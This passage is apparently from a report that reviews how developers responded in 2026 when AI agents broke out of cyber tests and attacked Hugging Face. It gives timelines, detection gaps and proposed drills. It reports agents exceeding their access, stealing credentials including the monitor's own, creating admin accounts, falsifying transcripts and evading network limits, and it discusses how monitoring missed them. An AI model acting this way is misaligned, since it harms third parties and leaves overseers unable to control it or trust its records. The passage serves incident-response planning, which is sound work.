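
The July attack led to the best-documented response to a breakout so far, because both companies published accounts of it. The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). All times are UTC.

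| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet, the day after cyber tests resumed |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server gives the agents internal data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last action by the agents that Hugging Face could recover |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
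| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual internal activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report all work with the main model's family shut down, and lock its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
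| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint from the family, which it had overlooked |

The 13 July entry comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach summarises the same reconstruction and gives 13 July as the day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

The next table compares OpenAI's response times with the sample tiers, authority table and reporting order from earlier sections. The limits in those samples are invented, and OpenAI never adopted them.

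| Measure | What happened | What the sample plan would require |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 11.5 days after the agents reached the internet; 8.3 days after the first data left Hugging Face | No fixed limit, but every other deadline runs from the first logged evidence |
| Decide and begin to contain | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert | The on-call engineer acts at once; a senior review follows within an hour |
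| Identify the source | Between 12 and 36 hours after the alert; 4 days after Hugging Face's disclosure | No limit, because containment does not wait for it |
| Notify the victim | The day OpenAI made the connection, about 9 days after the intrusion began | Within hours |
| Tell the public | 1 day after OpenAI made the connection | Once the details no longer help an attacker |
| Stop every version of the model | About 10 days after the alert | Pause all similar agents at once |

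OpenAI's timeline has no entry for the order to stop, so people outside the company cannot tell how long OpenAI took to decide and how long it then took to act.

Detection took up 98% of the time between the agents' first contact with the internet and the first step to contain them. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test. Cutting the response to the alert from five and a half hours to five minutes would have started containment only 2% sooner. Exercises that cover only the stop order therefore leave out the slowest step, detection.

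Still, the five and a half hours allowed further damage. Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own research systems since 9 July, and on 19 July they gained deeper access while staff investigated. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule for alerts from its monitors of agents' reasoning. The company aims for these monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule would not have covered the alert of 19 July, which came from an ordinary security tool. If it had, and each step had taken its full half hour, the runs would have stopped at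 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. A company that adopts such a rule should apply it to alerts from security tools as well as from reasoning monitors.

Gruetzemacher would go further in accidental cases and leave the first response to automatic circuit breakers, but he would escalate step by step against an adversarial system. Nobody at OpenAI could have known at 12:03 which kind of case they had. This favours an automatic first step that is narrow enough to be harmless in either case, such as suspending the flagged runs. OpenAI is building tools that would end a test if the people paged don't answer.

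The overlooked checkpoint was a simpler failure. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that the whole model family was shut down, but six days later they found another version. It had little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it. A developer that can't quickly list the versions of a model it is running will find it even harder to tell whether one is missing.

### What the victim did in the meantime

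Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems six days before OpenAI began to stop the agents. Just under 58 hours passed between the first leaked data and the last recovered action, most of them on a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

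Hugging Face's actions may not be the only reason the attack ended. In their outside investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. Few plans anticipate this problem. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would normally take days. A company can prepare for such refusals in an afternoon by giving its backup model an old attack log and checking whether the model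 will analyse it.

OpenAI identified its own agents almost by accident. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) discusses this episode.

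The case is also a good argument for early notice. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face about the credentials before it understood what had happened, and learned the explanation from the reply. If Hugging Face already had the server name on 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, a fuller exchange that day might have led OpenAI to stop the tests two days before agents broke deeper into its own systems. A playbook could include a rule that when anyone reports an attack by unidentified agents, the developer searches its own agents' traffic and asks the victim for server names and addresses to compare. Hugging Face had gone to the police about an unknown attacker, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on 21 July that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

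Almost all of these response times for OpenAI come only from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation and repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Hugging Face's records independently support the dates of the intrusion but not what happened inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is another reason to take timings from logs that agents can't edit.

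### The alarms before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. Three of them show where a plan could have helped.

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages through an internal service and reaching the internet without permission. Under the sample tiers, an unauthorised connection to an outside system triggers Tier 2, which would have paused similar agents 46 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

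On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. They may have reasoned that a hacking test would normally set off such alerts. This is a weak point in any plan, because the agents most likely to break out are also the ones whose normal work sets off alarms. For such tests, plans should therefore allow attacks on the assigned target and treat an attack on anything else as an incident.

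On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

That restart happened about two days after the discovery, and it shows why a restart test should vary the attack. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. An engineer who replayed the earlier incident exactly might have seen the same result and concluded that the repair had worked. Thirty-five hours later, agents got through by a different route. The leaders responsible for incident response also hadn't understood what the agents' messages to one another meant, although an internal team had seen them in May.

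The record also shows a flaw in the sample tiers, which raise an incident by one tier when the same weakness causes a third near miss within 30 days. The three alarms fell on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, a span of 40 days, so the rule would not have applied even if somebody had treated them as one problem. A 90-day window would have included all three.

OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but the company is evaluating its own monitoring and already knows what to look for. Outside testers could run the monitors on the old records, mixed with records of harmless runs, and publish how many of each set off an alarm.

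Any other developer could also use the published timeline as a ready-made tabletop exercise. A facilitator could give the on-call staff the facts of 27 June, without the outcome, and ask whether they would stop the test. If half of them would let it run, the developer should rewrite the trigger.

### What paused and what restarted

OpenAI's first known pause and restart of a model came before the attack. The company withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it ignored instructions and published its own test results. According to Transformer, an OpenAI researcher later wrote that the company had improved the safeguards and redeployed the model internally. Transformer puts the delay before public disclosure at at least ten weeks.

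After the July attack, OpenAI first stopped the test runs, then extended the halt to all work on the model family and its derivatives. According to its August report, the hacking test remained disabled, lower-risk cyber tests needed new approval, and each kind of work could resume only with limited network access and additional monitoring.

In August, OpenAI announced a wider pause. For two weeks, it had halted the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. That was 39 days after it had connected its agents with the attack.

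The next pause was broader still. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The exact trigger is uncertain, because the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date.

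Anthropic, by contrast, had no attack in progress to stop. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached three organisations' systems during tests, in incidents going back to April. The time to detect was therefore up to about three months. The time to contain is not a useful measure here, because the runs had probably ended long before they were detected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

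| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What is known about the restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early July | Cyber tests | Resumed on 7 July |
| OpenAI, from 19 July | The hacking test, then the main model's family and derivatives | Hacking test still disabled in the August report; other work cleared case by case |
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare the latest models for release | The pause lasted two weeks; the largest planned run started on 28 August |
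| OpenAI, September | Most training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | A condition, but no date |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | The pause lasted several weeks |

Neither company appears to have named who approved any of these restarts. OpenAI's technical report comes closest, stating that response teams reported regularly to executives and that the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed the repairs. But it also lists decisions for which OpenAI still has to clarify who is responsible, including pausing work, isolating a system and approving "restoration". OpenAI seems to have gone through its most serious incident without having settled who could make those decisions. The pauses still helped OpenAI get the highest of Guidelight's scores.

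### No incident has involved an escaped copy

No published account of these incidents reports that a model's weights left the developer or that copies kept themselves running elsewhere. In the July attack, the agents took credentials, data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face and left tools on outside machines, but the models directing the agents ran on OpenAI's servers. The small malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded ran on strangers' computers but contained no copy of the model.

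As a precaution, OpenAI moved the model family's weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys. These steps were sensible after agents had gained administrator access to part of its research systems, but they don't imply that a copy had left the company.

The delay of five and a half hours would be more serious in an escape. In that time, a connection of 1 gigabit a second could send out about 2,500 gigabytes, or more than two copies of the hypothetical frontier model. To do this, the agents would have needed access to the weights and an unrestricted connection, and there is no sign that they had both.

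The incidents therefore tested only the lower half of the sample plan. In every case, the developer could stop the model without outside help. Nobody had to persuade a cloud company to freeze an account, prove that a stranger's file matched a secret model, ask a foreign government for help or work out whether a second copy existed after the first one stopped. The cases provide no evidence of how long these steps would take, and a company that contains a breakout in an hour may still need days to deal with one copy abroad.

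A live drill could measure some of this without dangerous weights. With a cloud company's agreement, a developer could put a harmless open-weight model on an account rented under an invented customer's name, and tell its own staff only that an outsider has reported a copy. The five clocks would then run until the host froze the account. A second copy with another host, left out of the outsider's report, would show whether anybody looks for further copies, and using a host in another country would test the developer's contacts there. The drill wouldn't show how to deal with a copy that resists removal. At $2 an hour for each chip, running two small copies for a weekend would cost less than $200.
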